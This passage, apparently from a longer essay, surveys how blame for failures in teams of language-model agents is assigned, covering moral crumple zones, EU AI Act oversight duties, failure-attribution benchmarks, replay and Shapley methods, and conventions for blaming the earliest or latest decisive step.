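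In practice, people may be too quick to blame someone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator had little control over what happened but takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Someone who steers one agent in a team is at high risk of being blamed this way, because the log records who gave the command and when, but not the training decisions that determined how the other agents reacted.

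The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, disregard their output and stop them safely. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

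The oversight duty concerns the system being overseen, and a stop that is safe for one robot may be dangerous if other robots on the floor swerve around it. The duty also doesn't determine who pays for an injury. An overseer who has a stop button but can't foresee how the other agents will react would fit Elish's description well.

### Tracing failures in language-model teams

An investigator has to establish what happened before assigning blame. A team of language-model agents leaves a long transcript, and researchers have tested whether another model can read it and identify the agent and the step that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced this task with Who&When, a collection of annotated failures from 127 teams. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time.

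Results had improved by late 2026. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how an error passes from one agent to the next, then has a model judge whether correcting each suspect step would have made the task succeed. This method found the labelled step in 32.8% of the 58 failures from a hand-built team and 50.0% of the 126 from automatically designed teams, compared with 4.2% and 19.1% for random guessing. On the hand-built team's failures, it beat the previous best method by 3.45 percentage points, which means it found the labelled step in only two more of the 58 cases.

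Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts separately marked every faulty step in 289 transcripts, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might fault an agent for not searching the web first, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code. When the researchers sampled a model's answer several times, the answers together included many of the steps that the different experts had marked. The researchers conclude that earlier low scores came largely from counting only one answer as correct.

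High scores for identifying the step responsible for a failure can be misleading too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examines failures in which a single agent using tools raised no error. A rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of these failures the agent had given up early, so the label was placed near the end by convention. Replaying the runs confirmed a step that put the goal out of reach in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance.

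Researchers can also get reliable labels by causing the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failures made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed. The inserted error was certainly a cause, although a later agent may have had a chance to catch it.

A judge that reads only the transcript may also blame the wrong kind of cause. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026), a judge blamed the language model for 97 of 102 failures, while human labelers attributed 56 of them to the software that carried the model's instructions to its tools. The transcript did not show what that software had received. *Verifying the Verifiers* found the opposite bias in weaker judges, which tended to blame a defect in the task instead of the agent. Its best judge, which could run code and tests, agreed with people nearly as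 well as they agreed with one another. *VERSE* (2026) found that reading a transcript reveals the kind of failure far more reliably than the step at fault, and concluded that finding the step requires running the task again.

### Replaying the run

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests each step by restoring the exact state before it, drawing a new action from the same model and letting the run continue. It repeats this many times and measures how often the bad outcome still occurs.

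Suppose a greeter looks up a customer's order, a planner proposes a refund of €90 instead of €60, and a checker approves it. The money goes out automatically, and a writer confirms the refund to the customer. The planner gets the amount wrong half the time, and the checker misses one error in five.

| Step redrawn | Chance of a wrong refund |
|---|---|
| **Greeter looks up the order** | 10% |
| **Planner proposes the amount** | 10% |
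| **Checker approves it** | 20% |
| **Writer confirms it** | 100% |

Redrawing the greeter's step makes a big difference even though the greeter did nothing wrong, because the planner and the checker then choose again. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still has a clear effect, which here is the checker's step.

This refund went wrong only because the planner and the checker both failed, so Shah also offers a Shapley calculation, which holds some steps at their recorded actions and resamples the rest. The chance of a wrong refund is 10% with nothing held, 20% with only the planner's proposal held, 50% with only the checker's approval held and 100% with both held. Holding the planner's step adds 10 percentage points if we hold it first and 50 if we hold it second, for an average of 30. Holding the checker's step adds 40 or 80, for an average of 60. The checker gets twice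 the planner's share because it was less likely to fail.

Shah checked both calculations on artificial models with known answers. In a three-step run where the middle step decided the outcome, the latest-step rule identified that step. In a run that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, the Shapley calculation gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step almost nothing. The total was 0.909, and the correct value was 0.91. These results are good evidence that the program calculates correctly, but they don't show that the method finds the right step in real teams. The demonstrations also used mock tools, because repeating a real refund would pay it again.

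The refund example shows two weaknesses. First, an agent that always makes the same mistake gets no blame for it. If the checker approved everything, redrawing its step would change nothing, and the latest-step rule would blame the planner instead. Second, if a separate payer sent the money, holding its recorded payment of €90 fixed would guarantee a wrong refund whatever the other agents did. The Shapley calculation would then give the payer about 52 of the 90 points for carrying out an approved order, although Shah warns against blaming a step that only executes a decision.

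Replacing the action with a different one avoids repeating the mistake. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) used a model to propose up to three corrections for each step and reported successful repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures. The researchers reran the task for only 201 of these repairs. For the other 354, they relied on a model's prediction that the correction would work.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested every proposed correction by running it. Thirteen models each read 62 failed runs by an agent doing simulated back-office work and chose one action to replace in each run. The agent then continued alone from the replaced action, five times per correction. Because some runs recover by luck, the researchers subtracted the agent's success rate when they replayed its original action. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points,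 but the differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably. For five of the failures, no model found a correction that worked, perhaps because those runs contained several independent mistakes.

They also had models watch the same runs live, without knowing which would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it corrected failures afterwards, but by only 30.6 points when it had to step in during the run. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear gap. Still, the result calls for caution in judging what an overseer should have noticed, because a mistake that is easy to find afterwards may have been harder to recognise at the time.

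These replay results all come from single agents. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that replay can be unstable in a team, because changing one step also changes later prompts, tool results and how the agents coordinate. Those changes are part of the command's effect, though, so an investigator needs to measure them by repeating the run instead of removing them.

### Blaming the earliest mistake

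Often, correcting any one of several steps would have prevented a failure. Who&When blames the earliest such step, and Liao and colleagues and Xia and colleagues follow this convention. *DCFA* (2026) defends it by arguing that the earliest decisive error is the most useful one to repair. Under other conventions, a different agent may be held responsible. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, and *DeFA* (2026) compares how directly each step explains the failure.

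In the refund example, Who&When's convention attributes the failure to the planner. The rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* attributes it to the checker, because failure became inevitable only when the checker approved the amount. Shah's rule also attributes it to the checker. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives both agents a degree of responsibility of 1, because either could have prevented the wrong refund.

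The planner's step isn't clearly the better one to repair, either. Halving either the planner's error rate or the share of errors the checker misses would cut the team's rate of wrong refunds from 10% to 5%. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making the agent read the policy and correcting the payment are both valid repairs, but a benchmark with one label per failure would count one of them as wrong.

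The choice of convention matters especially when an operator steers part of a team, because the command always comes before the reactions. If we blame the earliest decisive event, responsibility tends to fall on the operator, even if an unsteered agent could easily have prevented the harm. It tends to fall on the unsteered agents if we blame the latest, even if the command left them no good option. When Tom stopped B at noon and Priya stopped A at one o'clock, Tom would be responsible under the first convention and Priya under the second, though the team would have fallen equally short if they had acted in the opposite order.
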